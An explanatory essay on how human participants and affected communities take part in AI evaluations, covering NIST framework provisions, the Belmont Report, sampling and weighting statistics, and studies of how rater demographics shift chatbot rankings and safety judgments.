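# Human participants and affected communities in AI evaluations: who should take part, how they must be protected, and how consultation informs risk assessment

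## Where do people come into an AI evaluation?

An AI evaluation is a structured test in which evaluators decide what they want to know about a system, give it tasks or have people use it, and record what happens. Companies evaluate products before releasing them, hospitals and public agencies before buying them, and governments when they want to know whether a new model is dangerous. Many evaluations involve nobody except the staff who run them. In a benchmark, a program puts a fixed set of questions to a model and scores the answers automatically. Early in 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued draft guidance on such tests. *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agency thinks benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well when the matter is subjective, keeps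 changing or has a person in the loop.

Suppose a regional health service wants to put a chatbot on its website. People type in their symptoms, and the chatbot advises them to call an ambulance, book an appointment or stay at home. A benchmark can show whether the chatbot recognises the warning signs of a stroke in a well-written case description, but not whether a frightened man of seventy will think to mention his numb arm, or what he will do after reading the reply. Evaluators need people to find that out, and people can take part in five roles.

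Test users try the chatbot with a health complaint, either one the evaluators invented or a real one of their own. The evaluators record what they type, how they understand the answer and what they would do next. Raters read the conversations afterwards and judge whether the answers were clear, polite and believable. Domain experts, here doctors and nurses, write the cases and decide which are emergencies. Sometimes they also work through the cases themselves, so that the chatbot's score can be compared with a human score. Red-team testers try to make the chatbot behave harmfully, for example by getting it to name a lethal dose of a common painkiller.

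The fifth role belongs to members of affected communities, the groups a system affects whether or not they use it. If the health service plans to close its telephone advice line once the chatbot is running, the people who depend on that line are an affected community, though very few of them may ever use the chatbot. The evaluators consult them about which harms to look for and what should count as a failure.

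Evaluators' obligations to a participant usually depend on whether they are studying her, employing her or asking her advice. Those obligations can change if the evaluators start using her contribution in a different way.

| Role | Usual position | What the evaluators chiefly owe | When the position changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test user | Subject of study | Informed consent, low risk, privacy, freedom to stop | The user only reports faults and the team collects nothing about her: closer to work |
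| Rater | Worker | Fair pay, clear instructions, warning of upsetting material | The team analyses the raters themselves, for example whether older raters judge more harshly |
| Domain expert | Worker | Pay, credit, room to record disagreement | The team measures the expert's own performance as a comparison for the system |
| Red-team tester | Worker | Pay, support after disturbing material, permission in writing for the attacks | The team studies which kinds of tester succeed, and why |
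| Member of an affected community | Adviser | An honest account of what is still open to change, payment for time, a reply | The team records the discussions and analyses them as research data |

The position of raters is the least settled. Many are crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks over the internet, and a team can go from using their judgements to studying the workers themselves without anyone noticing. Researchers have written papers on whether crowdworkers count as human subjects, meaning participants whom research law protects.

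### Two provisions of the NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a general guide for organisations that build or use AI, contains the most compact US guidance on the role of people in AI evaluations. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each with numbered provisions. Two provisions under "measure" deal with people. NIST's *Measure*, the chapter on this function in a companion Playbook, gives each provision an explanation, suggested actions, questions for an organisation to answer in its records, and a reading list.

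Under MEASURE 2.2, evaluations that involve human subjects should "meet applicable requirements (including human subject protection)" and be "representative of the relevant population". An evaluation can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. The health service could recruit a representative sample of its region but leak the participants' medical conversations, or it could protect thirty student volunteers well but learn almost nothing about patients over seventy.

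NIST notes that the law requires protection for human subjects in federally funded research, mainly through the Common Rule (the US federal policy for human subjects), and that some disciplines have requirements of their own. The standard procedures it lists are protecting subjects' welfare and interests, designing the evaluation to minimise risk, and completing mandatory training in the legal requirements. Much of this consists of obtaining informed consent and review by an ethics board.

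Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part after learning what participation involves and what the risks are. A test user of the health chatbot would need to know that she is talking to software, that its advice may be wrong, who will read the conversation, and that she can stop at any time without penalty. An ethics board, which US law calls an institutional review board (IRB), is a committee that reviews research on people before it starts. The board looks at the risks, the wording of the consent form and the choice of participants, and it can demand changes or refuse approval. Consent alone would not be enough, because a volunteer cannot see some of the risks, for instance that half the company has access to the folder where her transcript will be stored.

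The target population is the group the evaluators want to draw a conclusion about, and the sample is the people who actually take part. A sample is representative when it resembles the target population in the characteristics that influence the result. For the chatbot, reading ability and age probably matter a great deal. NIST ties the relevant population to the "context of use", and suggests that organisations compare their intended users with their actual ones. The health service might have designed its chatbot for adults asking about their own symptoms, then found after launch that a third of the questions come from parents typing on behalf of a child. A sample of adults describing their own symptoms would then not represent the chatbot's actual users.

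NIST's other suggestions under this provision include reporting results separately by race, age, gender, ethnicity, ability or region, and setting thresholds below which a dataset no longer counts as representative. NIST also concedes that collecting data that reflect the full range of a system's use is often difficult and sometimes impossible. Most of the suggested actions concern datasets: how to build them with people who know the context, check them, respect privacy and intellectual property, and obtain consent from those whose data go into them. The Playbook offers little for someone who spends an afternoon talking with a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. The closest it comes is a question for organisations to answer in their records about which protections they put in place for the subjects' safety and wellbeing.

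MEASURE 1.3 covers people as assessors and advisers. It calls for regular assessments by internal experts who did not build the system, by independent assessors, or by both. It also calls for consulting domain experts, users, outside parties and affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". Risk tolerance is how much risk an organisation is prepared to accept in pursuit of its aims.

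That qualifier is defensible because NIST wrote the framework for organisations of every size and sector, and a duty to consult the public about every spam filter would discredit the whole exercise. But it makes consultation depend on the organisation's own risk tolerance. The health service decides how much risk is acceptable, while the patients who lose their telephone line bear much of that risk. Read literally, the provision lets an organisation that tolerates harm to other people conclude that it need not consult them.

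The reasons NIST gives for consultation are stronger than the wording of the provision. The agency explains that AI systems are brittle, that their ways of failing are poorly described, and that they transfer badly from the setting in which developers trained them to other settings. Evaluators therefore have to test locally, keep monitoring, and look past averages to the "pockets of failures" where the consequences may be serious. People who live with a system are well placed to know where those pockets are. A chatbot could give sound advice in 95 per cent of conversations and still fail nearly everyone who describes pain in the idiom of one immigrant community, and an evaluator who has never met that community would have no particular reason to check.

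NIST therefore suggests that organisations try out prototypes with end users early and continuously, keep testing teams separate from development teams, and use participatory methods when a deployment changes, including when they switch a system off. It also suggests that they examine whether their channels for outside feedback are effective in drawing out, weighing and integrating what diverse groups contribute. This last suggestion comes closest to giving those groups influence over decisions rather than only a hearing, but nothing in MEASURE 1.3 obliges an organisation to act on what it learns or to explain why it did not.

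NIST also intends the framework for voluntary use. It has standing partly because of how it was developed. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's introductory page, credits more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government with contributing over 18 months. But a developer that ignores both provisions breaks no rule by doing so, and any obligation comes from research law where that law covers its evaluation.

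### A framework under revision

Both provisions belong to a text that NIST is rewriting. In a notice above the Playbook in July 2026, NIST said it was updating version 1.0 of the framework and would update the Playbook afterwards. In August it still described the new version as in progress. According to the page, one reason for the update is that the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026), the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations wrote to the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, in February 2026. They expected "targeted modifications" and asked officials to preserve the framework's core structure and functions.

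A change in terminology makes the revision harder to follow. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* traces the change to an executive order of September 2026. Under that order, federal agencies must call the technology "super intelligence" (SI) in official communications and non-statutory documents, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST now uses the new name in drafts such as *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which came out on 24 November and is open for comment until 22 February. This draft bears directly on evaluations with people, since uplift studies measure how access to an AI system changes what a person can do. The framework has kept its old name for now. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists an "AI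 Risk Management Framework".

NIST does not appear to have released a draft of the revised framework, under either name, by late November 2026, so it is unclear whether MEASURE 1.3 and MEASURE 2.2 will survive. Neither provision mentions any of the subjects that the White House wants removed, and "representative of the relevant population" is a statistical requirement familiar from medical device testing. The Playbook looks more likely to be cut back, because its advice on these provisions recommends a "demographically diverse internal team", input from diverse groups, and results broken down by race and gender. NIST could leave both provisions unchanged and still remove much of the advice on how to carry them out.

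### The Belmont Report

NIST's references for MEASURE 2.2 include the Belmont Report of 18 April 1979, which does not depend on what happens to the framework. The report was written by a national commission that Congress set up after the Tuskegee study was exposed. In that study, which began in 1932 and ran for forty years, the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Alabama and withheld treatment from them, even after penicillin had become the standard cure. The commission's task was to identify the ethical principles that should govern research on people. It settled on three, and much of US research ethics still rests on them.

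Respect for persons means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves, and giving extra protection to those whose capacity to decide is limited, such as young children or people who are gravely ill. The requirement for informed consent follows from this principle. Beneficence means avoiding harm, and making the possible benefits as large and the possible harms as small as the research allows. This requires weighing risks against benefits before the study begins, which is much of an ethics board's work. For the health chatbot, a board might ask what happens if a test user pretending to have a headache mentions real chest pain during the session.

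Justice concerns who bears the risks of research and who benefits from its findings. The commission applied this principle to the selection of subjects. The Public Health Service had placed the whole burden of its syphilis study on poor Black men in rural Alabama, although the disease was never confined to them. The commission concluded that researchers should choose people for reasons related to the problem under study, not because they are easy to reach or in no position to refuse. It also objected to research that relies on groups unlikely to benefit from the results.

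This already links protection to selection, and the link holds for AI evaluations. If a company hires raters in a low-wage country to read thousands of conversations about self-harm, for a chatbot it will sell only in rich countries, it puts the burden on people who will see none of the benefit, and good consent forms do not make this fair. Leaving people out can also be unjust. If the health service tests its chatbot only on fluent speakers of the majority language, everyone else avoids the inconvenience of the test but then gets a system that nobody has tested on people like them.

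Justice therefore often, but not always, favors the same participants as representative sampling. People in an acute mental health crisis are part of the chatbot's target population, but beneficence is a strong reason to keep them out of an early trial, when nobody yet knows how the chatbot responds to them. Evaluators who exclude them for that reason have acted properly, but they need to tell whoever decides on the release that they have no evidence about how the chatbot treats people in crisis.

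## What makes a sample of participants representative?

Whether a sample is representative depends on the claim evaluators want to support. Two hundred students might represent their own university very well but the patients of a health service very badly. Evaluators must therefore decide whom their evidence should cover before they can say whom it leaves out.

### From a claim to a sample

Choosing a representative sample starts with writing down the claim it should support. "The chatbot is safe" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify the users or the use. A study could disprove a more specific claim, such as "Fewer than one user in a hundred gets advice that would delay urgent care". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks every study to state the population, task, organisational setting and AI system for which its findings should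 hold, and what further evidence would be needed to extend them. NIST likewise suggests that organisations assess the external validity of all their measurements, meaning how well results from one context hold in another.

The claim determines the target population. Here, that is the people who use the chatbot, including parents who type on behalf of a child, rather than all adults in the region, many of whom will never open the website.

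Next, the evaluators need a list or channel for reaching that population, which survey researchers call a sampling frame. The health service could invite one in fifty users from its session log. If it instead emailed the patients whose addresses it holds, it would miss everyone who never gave one. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, describe a frame with such a gap. The US Census Bureau had a mobile number or an email address for about 81 per cent of the households on its address list, and it could invite only those to its Household Pulse survey. The polling company Ipsos recruited by post for a much smaller survey, and gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had no connection at home.

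The evaluators then select people from the frame. Finally, they compare the sample with what they know about the target population and adjust for the differences. This correction can only partly make up for a poor frame or careless selection.

### Probability, quota and convenience samples

In a probability sample, evaluators invite people at random from a list, and everyone on the list has a known chance above zero of being invited. If the health service draws 1,000 users at random and all of them answer, a percentage in the results will be within about three points of the true figure 95 times in 100. The evaluators can calculate this margin without knowing anything about the users, because a random draw does not favour satisfied people or good typists. In practice, many people ignore the invitation. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*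 (2023) notes that a panel's operators know the chance of selecting an address, but not the chance that the person who lives there will join.

In a quota sample, the evaluators fix how many people they want from each group and take whoever comes until the group is full. Prolific, a platform where people sign up for paid online studies, offers a "representative sample" of this kind for the United Kingdom and the United States. The standard version matches the national population only in age, sex and ethnicity. Combining five age brackets, two sexes and five ethnic groups gives 50 subgroups. Prolific gives each subgroup at least one place, divides the rest by census proportions, and fills the places mainly first come, first served. If places are empty after 48 hours, the researcher can drop the age limits on them.

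The top age bracket starts at 55, so the health service could fill it with 57-year-olds and never test its chatbot on anyone over 70. Everyone in the sample also uses an online research platform, a limitation that Prolific points out, and such people probably type more easily than the average patient. Researchers can afterwards calculate a "sample accuracy", the share of demographic requirements that the participants met. Prolific expects this to reach 95 per cent or more in most cases, but it doesn't measure how close the study's results are to the truth.

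A convenience sample consists of whoever was easy to reach. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study of different ways to display a model's reasoning, recruited people through announcements in class. Sixty-four began the session, and fifty were included in the analysis. If three of fifty students in such a sample take a chatbot's advice to "see a doctor today" to mean "some time this week", the evaluators know that the wording can fail. If they assign two versions of the chatbot at random, they can also learn which one worked better for these students. But they can't use the sample to estimate how often patients misread the advice.

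*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which tested a questionnaire on how reliable people find language models, is a good example of how to report a sample's limits. The researchers recruited 193 German- or English-speaking adults through university announcements and online advertisements. They called this a convenience sample rather than a diverse one, and made no claims about differences in age, education or cultural background.

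| Sample | How people get into it | What evaluators may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Chance selects them, and they accept | Rates in the target population with a margin of error, as long as those who decline do not differ much in what the study measures |
| Quota | They volunteer while their group still has places | Rates in the target population, but only if volunteers resemble everyone else in their group |
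| Convenience | They happen to be within reach | That a problem exists, or which of two versions works better for these people |

In 2021, Pew Research Center put the same questions to almost 30,000 US adults through three probability panels, which recruit people at random, and three opt-in samples, in which people volunteer online. It then compared the answers with 28 figures from high-quality government sources. The opt-in samples had met quotas for age by gender, race and ethnicity, and education, and Pew weighted all six samples the same way. The average error was still 5.8 percentage points in the opt-in samples, compared with 2.6 in the probability panels. For adults under 30 and for Hispanic adults, it was about 11 points compared with 3.6. Pew attributes much of this to "bogus respondents" who tend to click "Yes" regardless of the question. However, the opt-in samples were more accurate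 on turnout in the 2020 election, which all three probability panels overstated by 8 or 9 points.

Enns and Marshall (2026), who work for a firm that conducts both probability and non-probability surveys, argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that probability sampling by itself no longer signals accurate data. Their argument has some merit where pollsters can check their methods against past results. A 2013 task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, quoted in *The Accuracy of Measurements*, found that non-probability samples had often performed well in election polling but that the evidence was less clear elsewhere. AI evaluators usually have no comparable results to check against, since nobody publishes, for example, an official count of the people a chatbot has misled.

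*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) is the comparison closest to AI evaluation. It covers two US samples that answered the same survey about AI. One used Prolific's representative option, and the other was a fuller quota sample that also matched region, education and income. In the Prolific sample, 64 per cent of participants had had a conversation with an AI system, against 29 per cent in the fuller sample. Fewer than 1 per cent of the Prolific participants had not finished high school, against about 10 per cent in the fuller sample. Even after weighting to the census, the answers differed significantly on 82 per cent of the questions. Neither sample was random, so the comparison can't prove which one was right. The answers also date from late 2024, and many more people have probably tried a chatbot since then. Still, evaluators who want to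 know how newcomers cope with a system are unlikely to find many of them on a platform like Prolific.

### Samples from rich Western countries

Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) for the people who most often appear in convenience samples. Critics object that researchers test students in a few wealthy countries and then generalise to people everywhere. This is a criticism of the conclusion more than of the sample. A Danish health service, for example, has a largely WEIRD target population, so Danish participants suit it, though Danish students may not. Such a sample becomes a problem when a company uses it to test a system that it then releases worldwide.

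New AI tests also use old samples. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which compares language models' behaviour with the results of experiments on people, takes its human reference data from 12 studies dating from 1946 to 2007. The subjects were mostly university students in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and the Netherlands, and the only exception was a study of people in a US public park. Thirty-six replications add some evidence from other cultures, but the paper cautions against treating a good score as agreement with people in general.

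Recruiting outside the West does not guarantee a representative sample either. *Alignment Debt* (2025), a survey about the extra work people do to make AI usable, sought users of AI chat tools in Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Senegal through advertisements on X and Facebook and through university, professional and technology networks. People reached this way are probably better educated and better connected than most of their compatriots.

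### How 100,000 volunteers can be worth 278

Companies can often collect far more answers than any polling firm. Suppose the health chatbot has a million users and asks each of them whether the advice was helpful, and 100,000 reply. Most people would assume that so many replies must give an accurate picture. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an identity that shows how wrong they can be:

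error of the sample mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that took part, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much people differ, and ρ is the correlation across the whole population between taking part and the outcome. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to reply, ρ is close to zero. If satisfied users are more likely to reply, ρ is positive and the result is too favourable. The identity is exact because it follows algebraically from the definition of an average. The only assumption is that people's recorded answers are true.

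In the example, f is 0.1, so the square root of 0.9/0.1 is 3. With a correlation of 0.02, the error is 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 standard deviations. A random sample of n users has a typical error of 1/√n standard deviations, which is 0.06 when n is about 278. The 100,000 volunteers therefore give the health service an estimate about as accurate as one from 278 randomly chosen users.

Even a correlation of 0.02 between replying and finding the advice helpful can make a large survey's actual error much bigger than its stated margin of error. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." If half of all users found the advice helpful, the correlation would be 0.02 when 10.6 per cent of the satisfied users and 9.4 per cent of the dissatisfied ones replied. Hardly anyone would notice that gap, but 53 per cent of the replies would be favourable instead of 50. The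 usual formula would give a margin of error of about 0.3 points, a tenth of the actual error.

Collecting more replies in the same way barely helps. With ten million users, a million replies and the same correlation, f is still 0.1 and the error is unchanged. A random thousand of the 100,000 replies would be about as accurate as 217 randomly chosen users, so the other 99,000 add very little. The number of replies starts to matter when the sample covers most of the population. If 800,000 of the million users replied, with the same correlation of 0.02, the error would fall to 0.01 standard deviations, and the replies would be about as accurate as 10,000 random ones.

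Real surveys have had errors of this kind. Meng used the result of the 2016 US election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between responding to a survey and voting for Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, a survey of 2.3 million voters is about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Bradley and colleagues found a worse case in a Facebook survey with about 250,000 responses a week. In May 2021 it overestimated the share of US adults with a first COVID-19 vaccination by 17 percentage points, and its April estimate was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. An Ipsos survey with about 1,000 responses per wave was off by about four points in mid-May.

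Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample took part. Meng needed the election result, and Bradley and colleagues needed the government's vaccination figures. Without such figures, Meng suggests borrowing plausible values from similar studies and checking how far the conclusion would shift. A company that records how often each of its million users opens the chatbot can also calculate the correlation between frequency of use and replying. This differs from the correlation between satisfaction and replying, but it would show whether heavy users were more likely to reply.

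### What weighting can repair

Weighting means counting some participants more than others so that the sample's make-up matches the population's. Suppose older people are 20 per cent of the chatbot's users but only 5 per cent of a sample of 1,000, and that they get a harmful answer 10 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for everyone else. The evaluators then find 5 harmful answers among the 50 older participants and 19 among the other 950. The total of 24 gives a raw rate of 2.4 per cent.

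They weight each participant's result by their group's share of the users divided by its share of the sample. An older participant gets a weight of 20/5 = 4, and anyone else gets 80/95, or about 0.84. The weighted rate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 per cent, so the raw figure of 2.4 per cent was a third too low.

This correction reduces precision. A common approximation divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares, which here gives 1,000² / (50 × 4² + 950 × 0.842²), or about 679. The weighted sample is roughly as precise as an unweighted one of 679 people. This effective sample size covers only random error, whereas the 278 in the example of the volunteers also includes the bias. The weighted rate also depends heavily on 50 people. Two fewer harmful answers among them would lower it to 2.8 per cent, and two more would raise it to 4.4 per cent.

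Weighting assumes that, within each group, the people who took part resemble those who did not. Suppose the older participants all came from a computer course. They describe their symptoms well in writing and get harmful answers only 4 per cent of the time, while the rate for all older users is still 10 per cent. The weighted rate is now 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 per cent, but the true rate is still 3.6 per cent. The weights correct for age but not for computer skill, which affected who took part and which nobody recorded. To correct for it, the evaluators would have to measure the skill, know how common it is among all users, and include at least some older participants without it, because weights can only adjust for people who are in the sample.

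Survey estimates can have large errors even after weighting. The Census Bureau weighted its Household Pulse survey on education and race, among other things, but according to Bradley and colleagues it still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May 2021. Pauketat and colleagues tried to explain the gap between their two samples by age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI, but none of these reliably accounted for much of it. For moral concern about AI, about 96 per cent of the gap came from factors outside their model.

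Weighting also does not correct careless answers. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) notes that the methods for making nonprobability surveys more representative assume accurate responses. If a participant with a weight of 4 clicks "Yes" without reading the question, that answer counts four times.

### Small groups and results by group

A sample can match the population's proportions and still contain almost no information about a small group. If 1 per cent of the chatbot's users speak a particular minority language at home, a proportionate sample of 1,000 includes about ten of them. A sample of 300, the smallest "representative" sample that Prolific offers, would include about three, and if it were selected at random, there would be a one-in-twenty chance that it included none.

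*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) reports on a chatbot study with 170 participants from a single US crowdsourcing platform, including one Japanese participant, one Korean participant, and one American Indian or Alaska Native participant. One person's reaction may point to a problem worth investigating, but it cannot support a conclusion about the group.

Suppose none of the ten speakers of the minority language receives a harmful answer. Under the statistical rule of three, if no harm occurs among n randomly chosen people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. This is because, at a rate of p, the chance that all n people escape harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. If none of 1,000 people is harmed, the rate could still be 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 of the chatbot's million users. For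 ten people the rule gives 30 per cent (an exact calculation gives 26), so the chatbot could be giving harmful answers to about a quarter of the minority-language speakers even though the evaluators saw none.

Evaluators can include enough people from a small group by oversampling, which means recruiting more of them than the group's share of the population calls for. Suppose 1 per cent of users speak a particular language, and the evaluators recruit 200 speakers and 800 other users. If they find no failures among the 200, they can put the failure rate for speakers at no more than about 1.5 per cent. To calculate the overall rate, they weight each speaker at 0.05 and each other user at about 1.24, which gives an effective sample size of about 816. The overall rate is less precise than it would be with a proportional sample of 1,000, but the sample includes 200 speakers instead of 10.

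McKee (2023) points out in *Human Participants in AI Research* that making systems fair to marginalised groups requires data from vulnerable members of those groups, which puts their privacy and safety at risk. In a small community, a neighbour might recognise a participant from her age and illness alone.

Oversampling achieves little unless the evaluators also publish disaggregated results, meaning results for each group instead of a single average. A reader who sees only that 3.6 per cent of answers were harmful cannot tell that the rate was 10 per cent for older users. It is best to choose the groups before looking at the data, because if twenty groups are tested at the usual 5 per cent threshold, one will on average look unusual by chance alone. Evaluators should also report how many people each figure is based on.

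If a group is too small, the evaluators should say so and leave it out of the results. *Alignment Debt* dropped its 12 respondents in Ghana and 54 in Senegal, and reported on 411 people in Kenya and Nigeria. That was the right decision, although it left the study with no findings about two of the four countries it set out to cover. To report results by ethnicity or health, evaluators must also ask participants about them, which the law in some countries restricts.

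### When the general public is the wrong aim

A sample that mirrors a country's population can support claims about that population, such as how many adults would trust a chatbot with a medical question. Most AI evaluations are meant to support narrower claims. A hospital that wants to know whether radiologists rely too much on a program that marks suspicious shadows on X-rays needs a sample of radiologists, not of the general public. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on how people rely on AI advice, criticises the field's dependence on lay users and crowdworkers because this limits evaluation with the people the systems concern.

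When a study has several target populations, one mixed sample represents none of them well. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), which tested a way of communicating the risks and benefits of AI uses, recruited AI developers, compliance experts and ordinary people separately, using Prolific's filters for job role, use of AI at work and location. Excluding people can also be right. The questionnaire in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* is for non-expert users, so the researchers excluded anyone who had worked professionally in AI development.

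Evaluators who want to know whether a serious harm can happen should look where it is most likely. Ten people with poor eyesight and several prescriptions may reveal more dangerous misunderstandings than a thousand average users, but evaluators can't use such a sample to estimate the rate among all users. Red teaming moves even further from the average user, since it calls for people with the skill and persistence of an attacker.

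Proportionate samples also create a problem when the participants are raters, because groups of raters can differ in what they find offensive. If each group counts according to its share of the population, the majority decides whether a remark insults a minority. Choosing a sampling method cannot settle whether the majority should decide this, because that depends on whose judgement ought to count.

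Finally, even a perfect sample of chatbot users would include hardly any of the people who depend on the health service's telephone line. To find out how closing the line would affect them, the evaluators need a sample of callers, which they would have to draw from the line's records while it is still open.

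## Does it change the result who takes part?

Careful sampling matters only if different people judge the same system differently. Studies in which people compare or rate chatbots' answers suggest that they do. But most differences between groups are moderate, and members of the same group also disagree a great deal. The effect on a practical result, such as which of two chatbots a company releases, also depends on how the evaluators combine the ratings.

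### Which answers people prefer

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, linked people's ratings of chatbots to detailed information about the raters. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific. They reserved at least 300 places each for UK and US samples that roughly matched the census in age, ethnicity and gender. Participants held up to six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

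The rankings differed by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 placed four places lower among US participants, a small Llama model seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. These shifts may be partly due to chance, because the UK and US quotas left at most about 900 people for the rest of the world. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people could barely separate the top ten models.

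They also simulated what happens when only some people choose the model. They drew 100 people at random, picked the model those people rated highest, and calculated how well it suited everyone else. When only men chose, the US sample as a whole tended to get a worse model than when a representative group chose. When only white people chose, the average result across the US sample was slightly better, but non-white participants were worse off. Even the most popular model in the US sample was people's first choice only 45 per cent of the time when it appeared among the opening answers.

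The models in that study are long out of date. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, HUMAINE, with 28 models and 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. The researchers recruited from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and weighted the results using census data. Each participant sent the same messages to two unnamed models side by side, then picked a winner or declared a tie.

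Age made the most difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among older participants and overall.

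The age groups mostly agreed, even with a shift of 2.8 places. If an age group's ranking had nothing to do with the overall ranking, the average shift in a list of 28 would be about 9.3 places. Many of the lower-ranked models were also so close together that a tiny difference in votes could move one of them several places.

All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to participants and gains if evaluators believe they need carefully selected samples. They released their data, so others can check the finding. The study also found that 65 per cent of comparisons on "Trust, Ethics & Safety" ended in a tie, probably because people chatting about health or sport rarely test a model's safety. Preference studies of this kind therefore can't replace safety evaluations.

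Language seems to matter as well. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, divided votes on the public website LMArena by the language of the prompt. They calculated how often two different language groups, drawn at random according to their size, would favour different models. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, the groups differed 42 to 47 per cent of the time, usually because people who wrote prompts in English favoured one model and those who wrote in Chinese, Polish or Russian favoured the other.

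Those five pairs are the extreme cases, and the gaps may reflect the models as much as the voters. A model that writes clumsy Polish will lose votes in Polish even if Poles and Americans agree on what makes a good answer. People in HUMAINE also chose their own topics, so an age gap could arise because older and younger people ask about different things. The health service would want to know about such a gap whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the model's Polish is clumsy, the service needs a model that writes it better, whereas if groups prefer different kinds of answer, it could perhaps offer a choice of styles.

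### Which answers people consider unsafe

The best-known early evidence on safety judgments comes from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which has two collections. The larger has 990 conversations and raters from India and the United States. The smaller gives a closer view of groups within one country. It has 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each was judged by 123 US raters of varied age and ethnicity, compared with the usual three to five raters per conversation in safety datasets. The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work. They counted a conversation as unsafe for a rater who answered "Yes" to any of 16 questions about harm, bias and similar problems.

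About 60 per cent of the ratings were "safe" and 33 per cent "unsafe". Ethnic groups differed in how much their members agreed with each other, but their ranking depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most by a standard index of reliability, whereas white raters agreed most when measured by how many chose the most popular answer. Most of these groups had only 20 to 25 members, so we can't conclude much from either result about Latino or white Americans in general.

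In-house safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34 per cent of the conversations. In 30 per cent of all conversations, the expert found the exchange unsafe and the crowd found it safe, and in 4 per cent the reverse was true. The majority rule may explain part of this disagreement, because a conversation would count as safe even if 45 of the 104 remaining raters considered it unsafe.

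In that study everyone rated everything, whichever group a conversation was about. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, tested a method of red teaming that gives the people under attack more say. It works as follows:

1. A program writes an instruction for each tester. It names the rule the model should break, how aggressive to be, what kind of use to imitate and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which group to target, for example Black women.
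2. The tester picks a topic and tries to make the model break the rule.
3. Two raters from the targeted group judge the conversation on a four-point scale and explain their reasons. Doctors or other medical professionals judge medical conversations, and fact-checkers judge those on public affairs.
4. If the two ratings are at least two points apart, a third person reads both explanations and gives a rating as arbiter. The arbiter has to meet the same matching requirements, and all three ratings stay in the data.

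The researchers collected 8,360 conversations this way and also had people outside the targeted group rate some of them. Members of the group judged that the model broke the hate speech rule in 50 per cent of cases and outsiders in 41 per cent, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. For stereotypes the figures were 44 and 41 per cent, a difference that could well be due to chance. Members objected more often to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders objected more often when the model failed to contradict a user's offensive remark.

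Members of a group were not significantly better than other testers at getting the model to attack that group. This suggests spending a limited recruitment budget on raters first, which also spares group members from having to write abuse about themselves. The evidence for arbitration is weaker. The researchers judged that arbiters weighed both arguments carefully, but that doesn't show that their verdicts were more accurate.

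### Voters who choose themselves

The most widely cited chatbot rankings are based on votes from self-selected users. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site did not pay users or ask them to register, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that it had collected more than three million votes by April 2025.

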